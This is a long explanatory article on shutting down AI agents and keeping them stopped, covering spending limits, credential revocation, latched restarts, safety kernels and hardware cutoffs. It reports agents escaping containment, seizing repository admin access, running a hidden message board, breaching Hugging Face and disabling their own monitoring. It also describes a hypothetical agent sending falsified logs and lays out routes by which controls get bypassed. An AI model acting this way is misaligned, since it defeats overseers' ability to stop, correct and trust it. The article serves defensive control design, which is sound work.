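Spending limits are especially useful because they cap losses however fast the agent acts. If the bank lets the supplier agent pay out at most 2,000 euros a day, the agent can lose no more than that in a day, whether it makes 2 calls a second or 200. The limit has to apply to the total, because an agent limited to 500 euros per payment could still pay a false invoice for 1,250 euros in three parts. The bank should also enforce the limit itself, since a fault in the agent program could disable a limit that exists only there.

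Other partial cutoffs stop only some agents. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can block a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. Chan and colleagues suggest that online services give agents a separate "agent channel", which a service could close in an emergency while people kept their normal access. A bank that closed this channel would stop every customer's agents on it, including those working properly, but not agents using the ordinary website.

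Partial cutoffs have two weaknesses. A signed token keeps the permissions it had when the server issued it, so an agent with an hour left on a payment token may still be able to make payments for that hour, even though its next token will be read-only. Read-only access can also do harm, because an agent whose e-mail token still works can read suppliers' bank details and send them to someone else.

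### Standards for agent identity

South concludes that OAuth works well when an agent acts within one organisation while its user waits, but may not be enough when the agent works across organisations or long after the user has left. The supplier agent does both, since it deals with a bank and an e-mail provider and runs at night.

New standards are still being developed. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology has an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, drafts cover agent identity, delegated authorization for agents and "global token revocation". *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) lists the revocation draft, dated February 2026, as work in progress. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agent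 infrastructure as less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour.

A company can retire its own agents without waiting for these. South recommends a formal procedure, much like the one for an employee who leaves. As well as revoking the agent's current credentials, the company should delete its identity and pass the deletion on to every connected system. A proposed extension of SCIM, a standard that companies use to manage staff accounts, would let them delete agents' identities across systems in the same way.

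### What a cutoff can't reach

Like the other layers, a cutoff can't recall a payment that the bank has already accepted. It also doesn't erase what the agent has learned. Parakhin observes that an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context after it loses access to the database.

A cutoff can take effect in software before it does in law. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a company that has presented an agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard of the revocation. If the supplier agent also placed orders, the company might have to honour an order placed through a channel the cutoff had missed. The company therefore also has to tell its suppliers that the agent's authority has been revoked.

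Some agents don't use separate credentials at all. An agent that operates a web browser can work through a session in which a person has already logged in, and South warns that such agents bypass the controls on ordinary programming interfaces. Revoking the agent's tokens would leave that session open, so somebody has to end it too. (An agent may also be able to obtain new credentials, which is a matter for the measures against bypass.)

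The hardest accounts to close are those that nobody recorded. Some services let any program register itself and receive credentials without linking it to a responsible person, which leaves no record to trace later. Zhu and Wang would report the result of a shutdown as "indeterminate" if any such gap remained, however much time had passed without activity. Suppose a programmer once gave the supplier agent a key to an old payment account for testing and never recorded it. The company could revoke both tokens it knows about and receive a confirmation for each, but the agent could still pay from the old account.

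## Who decides that a stopped system may start again?

If nobody had disabled the supplier agent's nightly job at 14:01, the earlier steps would have stopped the agent for only a few hours.

### Why stopped software comes back

Programs crash often, and companies don't want customers to wait until an engineer notices. Cloud software therefore treats a stopped process as a fault and restarts it. In Kubernetes, an operator typically records how many copies of a program should be running, and a controller compares that number with how many are running. If an operator kills the only copy without changing the recorded number from one to zero, the controller starts another.

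A lasting stop has to end the process and also change the intended state, which is the record of what should be running. For example, systemd manages background services on most Linux servers. If an operator kills a service's process directly, systemd may restart it within moments, depending on the settings. If the operator tells systemd to stop the service, it stays down until a person, another program or a reboot starts it. Disabling the service as well removes its automatic start at boot. Masking it blocks every start, even a manual one, until somebody removes the mask. A manager who orders a stop probably wants something close to masking, but an administrator in a hurry may only kill the process.

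A company usually stores the intended state in several places, so a lasting stop of the supplier agent would have to change it in all of them.

| What can start the agent again | Why it exists | What a lasting stop has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Process manager | Repairs crashes | The number of copies that should run |
| Scheduler | Pays new invoices every night | The nightly entry |
| Deployment tool | Keeps servers in line with a master file | The master file, or the tool will undo the other changes |
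| Queue | Delivers unfinished items again | The queue's status, to "held" |
| A colleague | Suppliers are complaining | What the colleague can see about the stop and the reason for it |

Restarted software may also pick up where it left off. Many agent programs save a checkpoint, a copy of the conversation, the plan and the steps completed so far, so that a crash doesn't waste hours of work. If the supplier agent resumes from its last checkpoint, it still has the wrong account number and the goal of paying the next invoice. Starting from nothing isn't safe either, because the agent would have no record of the 3 payments it already sent and might send them again. The staff need to read through the memory, throw out the unreliable parts and keep the payment log.

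### Resetting a machine does not start it

Machine designers dealt with unwanted restarts long ago. An emergency stop must be latched, meaning that once someone presses it, the machine can't run again until someone deliberately resets it, as the American standards body ANSI explains. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850, the reset must be intentional and must not itself start the machine, which stays still until someone gives a separate start command. Otherwise, a worker who reset the button could set a blade moving while a colleague's arm was still inside.

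The switch maker IDEC tells users to find out why someone pressed the emergency stop button and confirm that the machine is safe before resetting it. A control room can't do this for several linked machines at once. According to *When the emergency stop is operated on a machine*, Pilz's answer to a customer's question, a person may reset the stop only at the device that triggered it. Someone there can see whether the danger has passed.

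These rules barely specify who that person should be. ISO 13850 even advises against emergency stops that need a key to release them, because of the risk of injuring a hand. The US lockout rule for people who service machines, 29 CFR 1910.147, is much stricter. A worker cuts off the machine's energy and fits a personal lock to the switch, and normally only that worker may remove it. When a group works on the machine, each member fits a lock, and the power stays off until every lock is off. If a worker goes home and leaves a lock on, the employer may remove it only under a set procedure, which requires checking that the worker isn't on the site, trying to reach them, and making sure they know about the removal before they resume work.

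### A latched stop for an agent

For the supplier agent, the latch could be a short record on a system that the agent program can read but not change. The record would list what the stop covers, who ordered it and why, and who may release it. Any software that can launch the agent would check the record first and start nothing if it found a stop or couldn't read the record. Releasing the stop would only change the record. Starting the agent would require a separate command, so staff could first review what was about to run.

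Each stop order needs to be a separate hold, like the personal locks, so that releasing one doesn't release the others. Suppose the finance manager stops the agent over the account number, and an hour later the security team stops it because the bank token has turned up in a log file. If both orders only set the same switch to "off", the manager's release also cancels the security team's stop.

The lockout rule lets the person in danger decide when to release the lock, which only partly suits software. The finance manager knows why she stopped the payments, but she can't judge whether a programmer has properly repaired the agent's memory. She also takes the calls from unpaid suppliers, which may push her to restart too soon. It is sensible to require two approvals. The manager confirms that her reason for stopping the payments no longer applies, and an engineer who didn't make the repair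 confirms that the controls work. The engineer's approval adds little if it is given because the manager has already approved. The agent must not have access to either approver's account.

Requiring two people also makes a justified restart slower. If each can be reached 90% of the time and their absences are independent, both are available 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Naming three people and accepting any two raises this to 97.2%. A company should also name deputies in advance, for the same reason that the lockout rule has a procedure for the worker who went home.

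### The restart at OpenAI

The fullest public record of a restart that went wrong comes from the OpenAI incident of July 2026, in which agents used a shared software repository as a message board. It began in May, during training, when an agent left a note there asking for a missing file. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access, but some had gained it by late May, and by late June they had administrator rights over the repository.

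According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents' activity knocked the repository out of service on July 4. On July 5 responders found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control, so they took the repository offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version came online early on July 6. The team also removed a shared credential from new work and blocked the weak points it knew about. The evaluations of hacking ability resumed on July 7.

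This was a fairly thorough repair of a broken server. But the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Rebuilding the repository cleared the board only as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt repository came online, and had a new board by that afternoon.

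The restart was also large. The evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by researchers from two AI safety organisations. More batches followed on July 10 and 11, and their agents also joined the board. Newly launched agents had no memories of the earlier runs but could read the discoveries other agents had posted.

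Between July 10 and 13, agents broke into Hugging Face using software flaws they had found and login details that people had accidentally left exposed online. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and copied private data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, without yet knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

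OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. By July 20, they had connected the activity to Hugging Face. The technical report shows that stopping everything took longer.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or blocked |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Active runs of the evaluation |
| July 20 | New launches of the evaluation, 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and 311 repositories they had used for messages |
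| July 23 | All known work with the main model's family, and access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
| July 25 | Training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Another saved version of the same family, which had seen little use |

Blocking new launches on July 20 changed the intended state, which the response two weeks earlier had changed only briefly. The July 29 entry shows that an inventory can be incomplete. Staff had reported all work with the model family shut down on July 23, but six days later they found a version they had missed. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it.

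OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. The technical report lists "approving restoration" among the decisions that need a clear owner but doesn't name one. An internal group of safety leaders advises OpenAI's leadership, and a board committee oversees safety and security, so the decision stays inside the company, which loses time while the system is down. Outsiders have little basis for judging how well this works, because METR's review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes, and the account of the July 7 restart is OpenAI's own.

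### What should be true before release

An agent that used a wrong account number needs a much smaller investigation than one that broke into another company, but the same conditions for restarting apply to both.

The people approving the restart have to understand the cause, including why the agent behaved as it did. On July 7 OpenAI's responders knew how agents had gained control of the repository, but they hadn't removed the agents' reason for looking for a way out. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, some of which may have been impossible, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. The restart gave new agents the same unsolved tasks and a repaired version of the same repository. Since then, OpenAI has been training models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task looks broken. For the supplier agent,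 the staff would need to know where the wrong account number came from. Correcting it in memory won't help for long if the agent copied it from a forged invoice that is still in the mailbox.

Replacing credentials has to include replacing anything that could produce new ones. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository's storage. Although the new agents had played no part in the original break-in, they used this material to regain administrator access without repeating it. The supplier agent's company should issue new bank and e-mail tokens, even if it has no evidence that anyone copied the old ones, and search its logs and backups for similar material.

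Queues are fairly easy to inspect, because staff can check one item at a time. Memory is harder, and a trained model is harder still. The model that drove the Hugging Face attack was trained while the first message board existed, and during that training OpenAI's systems sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Wiping the board removed the agents' notes but left whatever the model had learned. After another model got around its restrictions on September 20, OpenAI decided not to resume that model's training and planned a fresh run, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Retraining is an expensive way to remove learned behaviour, and it works only if the new training doesn't reward the same behaviour.

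Controls need testing against routes that nobody used last time. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt repository failed, but agents found another way out two days later. OpenAI now plans to regularly attack its research systems with its own models. The stop mechanism needs testing too. During the September incident, a monitoring alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Before returning the supplier agent to service, the company should order a stop on the repaired system, leave it overnight, and check in the morning that nothing has started.

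The system should then restart in stages, with limited permissions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company did this after the July incident. It first halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed each kind of work separately, moving safety research to the new environments first. For two weeks, it also paused one form of training on the latest models it planned to release. In mid-August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

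A staged return for the supplier agent might look like this.

| Stage | What the agent may do | When it moves on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoices and propose payments, which staff make themselves | 50 proposals in a row are correct |
| 2 | Pay suppliers whose account details haven't changed, up to 500 euros a day | 300 payments in a row are correct |
| 3 | Work within its normal limits | |

The number of correct actions required at each stage matters because a short clean record proves little. An agent that gets 6% of its proposals wrong has about a 5% chance of getting 50 in a row right (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045), so the first stage reliably catches only agents with an error rate of about 6% or more. An agent that gets 1% of its payments wrong has a similar chance of getting 300 in a row right. Both figures assume that errors are independent, and a clean run of either length can miss a fault that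 appears only in unusual cases, such as when a supplier changes banks.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argues that it has become necessary to require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A pause can follow a simple rule, like OpenAI's expectation that staff halt a run if they can't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Requiring even an imperfect safety case for a restart means that the system stays off unless the people who want to restart it can show that it's safe.

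OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days, and training resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Later that month, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had tightened security and barred internet access before resuming.

### What a slow restart costs

OpenAI says its new safeguards caused great cost and delays to its research. It estimates that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts put the computing cost of investigating the July incident at between $4 million and $15 million. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for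 several weeks after its own incidents. But these pauses affected research, and OpenAI's work on customer products continued. The evaluations OpenAI restarted on July 7 were also internal. They help the company decide which safeguards a model needs, so delaying them did some harm to safety, but nobody depended on them for a service such as a payment or a prescription.

A service that people depend on can't stay stopped as long, and the limit depends on how much of the work staff can do by hand. Suppose 40 invoices arrive every day and staff can pay 25 of them without the agent. The backlog grows by 15 a day and reaches 150 invoices after ten days, or six days of manual work. If suppliers allow 30 days for payment, the company can investigate for ten days without paying anyone late. An agent that assigns ambulances has no such margin. Its operator needs trained dispatchers and a working manual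 system before the first emergency stop, because otherwise the pressure to restart will be overwhelming, regardless of the release rules.

The company can also weigh the benefit of another day of investigation against its cost. If a day's delay costs 2,000 euros in overtime and a bad restart would cost 50,000, the extra day pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a bad restart by more than 4 percentage points. Nobody will know these figures exactly. Early in an investigation, when the cause is still unclear, a day could plausibly lower the risk by far more than 4 points. After two weeks of finding nothing new, another day may not lower it that much.

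For most agents, a deadline for deciding whether to restart is safer than a stop that expires by itself. If nobody has released or renewed the stop after, say, 24 hours, the system alerts a more senior person and keeps the agent off. Some operators might prefer automatic expiry so that a forgotten stop can't cut off a service for a week, but it would defeat the purpose of a latch, since the agent would restart whether or not anyone had found the fault.

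The best argument against strict release rules is that they discourage people from stopping anything. If every stop means two weeks of paperwork, the finance manager who sees a suspicious account number may let the payments run while she checks it. An emergency stop on a machine is easy to reset partly so that workers will use it. The release conditions should therefore depend on what the investigation finds. If the account number is correct, two people should be able to confirm that and release the agent within minutes. If the agent has been using a credential that nobody gave it, it should stay stopped for longer, and the company should expect to pay its suppliers by hand for some time.

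## How is a system kept from restoring its own authority?

A latched stop, a held queue or a revoked token restrains the supplier agent only as long as the agent can't undo it. An agent must therefore have no power to alter, disable or overrule what stops it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring during routine tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

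### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers faced this problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that defences against outsiders were largely adequate. The unsolved problem was a malicious user who already had access and could write programs to search the operating system for flaws and then suspend its controls. An AI agent that can run commands is in much the same position, whether or not anyone meant it to be hostile.

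Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a running program to use data, a device or another program with what its user may do. It also checks the kind of use, so that permission to read a file doesn't become permission to change it. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- Always invoked: every request passes through it, including the operating system's own.
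- Tamper-proof: no program or unauthorised person can alter it.
- Small enough to verify: people can analyse and test it thoroughly enough to establish that it is correct.

Operating systems of the time had 100,000 instructions or more, and most of that code ran with full privileges, so a mistake almost anywhere could give an attacker control. Anderson hoped to move security decisions into a small part that people could check.

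For the supplier agent, the monitor could be a gate between the agent program and the bank. If the program has another route to the bank, the gate isn't always invoked. If the program can edit the gate's settings, the gate isn't tamper-proof. If the gate is a large product with dozens of plug-ins, nobody can say with confidence whether it works. Even a gate that meets all three requirements only enforces the permissions it receives, so it would allow a payment to the wrong account if that account were on the approved list.

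### Four properties of a safety kernel

Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, apply the same idea to AI agents. They object that many current controls, such as system prompts and output filters, sit inside the agent's own program, where anything that influences the agent may also reach the control. They want four properties instead:

1. The control runs as a separate process. The agent can query it but can't change its code, settings or stored data.
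2. The control checks every consequential action before it takes effect, and it sits on the only path to that action.
3. The control fails closed. If it doesn't answer, or its answer lacks a valid signature, the action doesn't happen. If it is missing at start-up, the agent doesn't start.
4. Every allowed action leaves signed evidence in a log that outsiders can verify, under a key that the control itself doesn't hold.

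The separate process and the single path closely match Anderson's tamper-proof and always-invoked conditions, but nothing on the list requires the control to be small. Dobrin and Chmiel present the kernel as a way to make an agent corrigible through how people deploy it, whatever the agent's incentives. The name "unfireable" fits because an agent that disabled the kernel would also disable itself.

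Checking an action before it runs matters most when it can't be undone. OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the company's monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the monitor identifies a concern. Such monitoring can still reveal a suspicious pattern across many actions, but it can't replace a check that can block a request before it reaches the bank.

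The kernel's main test used a replica of a production system whose research loop modifies its own components. Dobrin and Chmiel drove the loop with an adversary built to escape, which attempted 1,000 modifications. The kernel refused all 704 aimed at the safety-critical core and allowed the other 296, which were harmless. With the operator's kill switch on, it refused 300 more, including 91 harmless ones. In a separate campaign of 6,240 authorisation requests, none got past the kernel.

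These results are good for the attacks tested, but the same two researchers built both the kernel and the adversary, and no outside team has attacked a live deployment. They also assumed that the adversary couldn't read the operator's signing key. Even if the 704 attempts were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero successes would show only that the success rate is below about 0.4%, at 95% confidence, and a determined attacker doesn't choose attacks at random.

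The kernel also comes with a machine-checked proof that the code deciding whether a request may proceed after a fault fails closed. The proof covers all 12 combinations of that code's three states and two yes-or-no inputs. The parts that sign tokens, keep the log and apply the policy have only ordinary tests. The kernel does not stop an operator who holds the key from signing a bad policy. Dobrin and Chmiel also leave open how several agents might weaken one another's controls.

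### Four states, with one-way moves

A control outside the agent needs a record of what the agent may currently do. A simple version has four states.

| State | What the agent may do | What an outside approver must do to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Act within its limits | |
| Paused | Nothing new, though its credentials stay valid | Release the pause |
| Revoked | Nothing, since other systems refuse its credentials | Have new credentials issued |
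| Locked | Nothing, and no software may start it | Remove the lock, then have new credentials issued |

The agent may move itself down this table but never up. Of the 12 possible moves between the four states, the agent may make the 6 that reduce its authority. The other 6 need the outside approver, under the release rules already described. Since every move open to the agent lowers its authority, no sequence of them can raise it. This holds regardless of the agent's motives or intelligence, but only if the agent can't change the record in any other way, so a reference monitor must protect the record.

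*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, describes a similar rule, under which a user's stated intent can reduce an agent's authority but never expand it. The survey found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. It also warns that an agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed. An approval to resume should therefore have an end date.

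An agent needs a working mechanism to put itself into a more restricted state. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on two weeks in which twenty researchers used, and tried to break, agents with e-mail accounts, chat channels and command-line access. Under pressure from one researcher, an agent named Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it replied again each time someone new addressed it. It had no command to halt its own processing.

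### Four rules that must always hold

Engineers call a statement that stays true whatever a system does an invariant. The one-way moves are secure only if four invariants hold.

**The agent can't issue credentials to itself.** Agents at OpenAI regained administrator access in July 2026 when a model used leftover signing-key material to create a new administrator credential, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent therefore must not be able to access the keys that sign credentials.

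**The agent can't edit its own policy.** *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon in which only a human or the agent's parent writes the record of an agent's permissions. In *Agents of Chaos*, by contrast, the agents could modify their own operating instructions. One of them, Ash, also kept a set of rules in an online document that a stranger could edit. When the stranger added new rules, Ash followed them by trying to get other agents to shut down. A policy therefore needs protection from outsiders as well as from the agent.

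**No sub-agent has more authority than its parent.** Checking sub-agents one at a time isn't enough. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, give the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and produces two successors. If each inherits the full limit, neither exceeds what the original could do, but together they can spend 200. If *R* is what the original has left to spend and *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the successors' limits, the rule has to be

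*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ ≤ *R*.

A shared total also catches some repeated actions that an idempotency key would miss. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent that gets no answer may replan, split the purchase or switch tools instead of repeating the same request. The new attempt then no longer carries the old identifier.

**The agent can't act when the control is unreachable.** Otherwise, a crash of the control or an attack on it would leave the agent unrestricted.

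The supplier agent's original design could break all four.

| Invariant | How the original design could break it | What the company should change |
|---|---|---|
| No credentials issued to itself | A refresh token lets the program renew its own access | The issuer checks the state record before each renewal |
| No editing of its own policy | The program can write to the server that holds its schedule and payment limit | The schedule moves to an account the program can't use, and the bank enforces the limit |
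| No sub-agent with more authority | Copying a 2,000-euro daily limit to both sub-agents lets the three spend 6,000 | All three draw on one total, which the bank counts |
| No action without the control | The program sends payments straight to the bank | The bank key moves to a gateway that pays only with the control's approval |

Restoring a backup can undo a revocation. Suppose the company revokes the agent's authority on Tuesday and restores Monday's backup on Wednesday. The restored program is identical to one that had permission to pay, so a system that recognises agents by their code might give that permission back. Zhu and Wang would treat every restored or replaced version as a new agent that needs its own authorisation. Restoring a backup does not reverse the old version's spending. Dependent sub-agents and later versions that were offline during a revocation lose their authority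 as soon as they next try to act.

### Separate duties, renewal signals and logs

Under separation of duties, an old accounting rule, the person who prepares a payment doesn't approve it. In L3M, nobody who can write an effect may also authorise it. For instance, an agent may edit a file of build commands, but only a human can approve it for use. The approval applies to a hash of the file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, so any later edit cancels the approval. The finance manager could approve a list of 40 payments in the same way. If the agent then changed one account number, the fingerprint would no longer match and the gateway would refuse the list.

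The approvers have to be independent in fact, which Zhu and Wang judge by who controls each one, whatever name it goes by.

Like a short lease on a token, a renewal signal makes a stop work even if nobody can send an order. The control sends a signed message at regular intervals, and the payment gateway blocks payments when the messages cease. The gateway has to do the watching, since a program that watched for its own signal could ignore the silence. (In OpenClaw, the software behind the *Agents of Chaos* agents, a "heartbeat" does nearly the opposite. It prompts the agent every 30 minutes to look for work.)

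A longer interval delays stops but makes needless ones less likely. Suppose the control sends a signal every 10 seconds, the agent makes 2 payments a second, and the network loses 1 signal in 1,000 at random.

| The gateway blocks payments after | Payments possible once the control fails | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 missing signal | Up to 20 | About 8.6 a day |
| 3 missing signals in a row | Up to 60 | About one in 300 years |

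The figures in the last column come from multiplying the 8,640 signals sent each day by 0.001 and by 0.001³. Real networks lose messages in bursts, which would make needless stops in the bottom row far more common. An attacker could also cause a needless stop by overloading the control, as Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge. Such stops are acceptable for supplier payments but may not be for ambulances.

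Logs help reveal a bypass that the other measures missed. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the one before. If somebody changes the entry for invoice 118, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. An intruder who could rewrite every later entry might still hide the change, so someone outside the system should keep a signed copy of the latest hash. Dobrin and Chmiel's log also lets an auditor work out from the policy and the request what each decision should have been. This would expose a compromised kernel that had begun approving everything, but only after the payments had gone out.

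### Attacks on the stop channel

People who want an agent stopped and people who want it to keep going both have reason to attack anything that can stop it.

*Agents of Chaos* describes the case, mentioned earlier, in which a stranger took the name of an agent's owner and ordered a shutdown. When the stranger changed display name in a channel they had already used, the agent, Ash, noticed that the account's permanent ID wasn't the owner's and refused. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of that exchange and accepted the name. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. They add that this works only on one platform, and that agents remain vulnerable as long as they rely on the identity a person presents, without cryptographic proof or several independent checks.

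The false order also gave the stranger administrative control, which a stop order shouldn't be able to grant. If stop orders can only move an agent down the table of states, a forged one can interrupt the agent's work but can't give anyone new powers.

The people behind Triton, the malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, had the opposite aim. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they went through the plant's ordinary and industrial networks to reach its safety controllers. The malware gave them complete remote control of these, so a dangerous process could have kept running with nothing to stop it. Bugs in the malware led several controllers to detect an anomaly, and the accidental shutdown that followed exposed it. The attackers later broke into a file server again to learn how the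 plant had responded. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

Both kinds of attack affect what a stop order must contain. If the payment gateway accepted the single word "stop" without proof of the sender, any stranger could halt the company's payments. A digital signature from the finance manager fixes that, but the message still doesn't specify what to stop, so somebody could copy it and send it to the payroll agent. They could also send it to the gateway again next week, after the staff have released the hold. The signature therefore has to cover the order's target and scope, an expiry time, and a unique number that lets the gateway reject repeats.

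A valid signature proves that the finance manager sent the order, but the gateway also has to check that she has the right to order a stop of that scope. For example, she may be allowed to halt supplier payments but not payroll.

Orders to resume need the same checks, and mistakes in checking them are worse because accepting a forged or copied order restores authority. If a stop and a permission conflict, the stop should take precedence. In Dobrin and Chmiel's tests, a genuine operator order could override the kernel's usual refusal, but the kernel refused the same order once the kill switch was on.

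A company could keep these checks from delaying an urgent stop by letting any employee with an ordinary staff login pause the supplier agent, while requiring a signed order from a named person to revoke or lock it. A prankster could then hold up payments for an hour, but the company can tolerate that delay.

### Could a capable agent find a flaw anyway?

All these measures depend on software, and software has flaws. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used some flaws that they had found themselves. A capable enough agent might find a flaw in any gate, signature check or state record, and a single flaw may be enough. Careful developers miss things too. Dobrin and Chmiel translated their kernel from one programming language to another and tested whether the two versions behaved alike, but after deployment, the first run of a fuller daily comparison found nine differences that the earlier,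 sampled checks had missed.

Anderson proposed the oldest solution, which is to make the trusted part smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that programmers leave one exploitable flaw in every 1,000 lines of code. A control of 100,000 lines would then have about 100 flaws, and one of 2,000 lines would have about 2. Reviewers have a reasonable chance of finding both flaws in the smaller control, but being small doesn't guarantee that it has none.

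Formal proof can go further than testing because it covers every possible input. Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs about a program's own code. They proved, among other things, that no agent grants itself authority and that a sub-agent's permissions at launch never exceed its parent's. A code change that breaks a proved property doesn't compile.

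They are also unusually open about what each proof doesn't cover. For example, the proof that a group of agents can't outspend its root covers only a single round of lending. The system relies on its build process, rather than a proof, to prevent agents from forging permission tokens. Zhu and Wang's theorems likewise assume that every protected action passes through the control, so they don't cover payments made by a route the company forgot to put behind it.

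Physical separation doesn't depend on the agent's software. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, can quarantine an agent from separate hardware when it tries to leave its sandbox, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. The separate hardware still runs software, but an agent that takes over its own server doesn't automatically control the other machine.

No software control deserves complete trust, as the objection says. But the objection is much weaker when the agent would have to get past a small gate that has been partly proved correct, a signing key on another machine, and a bank that enforces its own limits. A flaw in one of these gives the agent little help with the others, unless the company has connected them for convenience.

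That condition was not met in the Triton attack. The safety controllers had a physical key switch that software could not turn. The malware could work only while the key was in the "program" position, according to the security advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database. But Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the key was in that position during the attack, and that the plant had connected its safety system to the operations network against standard practice. The FBI now advises plants to isolate their safety networks, audit the keys regularly and show operators an alarm whenever a switch is in the program position.

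## Can the servers, chips or electricity be cut instead?

A payment gateway or a signing key on another machine helps only if somebody who controls the agent's software wants to stop it and can. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes four ways this can fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. The developer may be unable to act because the system is acting by itself. The system may be using the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four failures by deceiving or pressuring the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, so they may well occur together.

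The most ordinary of these is that companies may be unwilling to shut their systems down. *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that it's hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026, for example, did not extend to its customer products.

Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a developer's model, trains it further for commercial hacking work, and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, which houses many companies' machines. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm falsified logs. The developer has no control over the agent or its hardware, and nobody has a full list of credentials to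 revoke, but people can find the building where the machines are.

Someone could then act on the equipment or its connections. The table lists the options from narrowest to widest reach, with rough times measured from the decision to act.

| Measure | Who can do it | How fast | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the cloud account | The cloud provider | Minutes | Users of anything else in that account |
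| Isolate the network | The provider for one machine, many carriers for a whole site | Minutes for one address, far longer for every route | One machine's users, or everyone at the site |
| Shut down the servers | The data centre's operator | Minutes if willing, longer under a court order | Other customers on the same machines |
| Withhold permission to compute | Whoever holds the licensing keys | Possibly days | Everyone whose chips the refusal covers |
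| Cut the power | The utility or grid operator | Moments at the grid, but backup power may last days | Every customer in the building |

### Accounts, networks and servers

Suspending an account is the easiest of these because cloud providers already do it routinely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware and rates account suspension as deployable now. However, a customer can move to another provider, perhaps in a country with looser rules, and a firm that owns its machines has no account to suspend. Suspending the account that runs the supplier agent would stop the agent program and any payroll software in the same account. The bank token would remain valid, and staff might lose access to the payment log if the company kept it in that account.

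Network isolation can be narrower. Feldgoise and colleagues note that an operator can block a single internet address or cut the connections between many. An isolated machine keeps running, which preserves its memory for investigators but also lets the agent keep using whatever it can still reach inside the building. Isolating a whole data centre against its operator's wishes is much harder. According to Colgan and colleagues, the authorities would have to reach many private companies, including carriers and the exchanges where networks meet, and a single missed route could leave the agent online.

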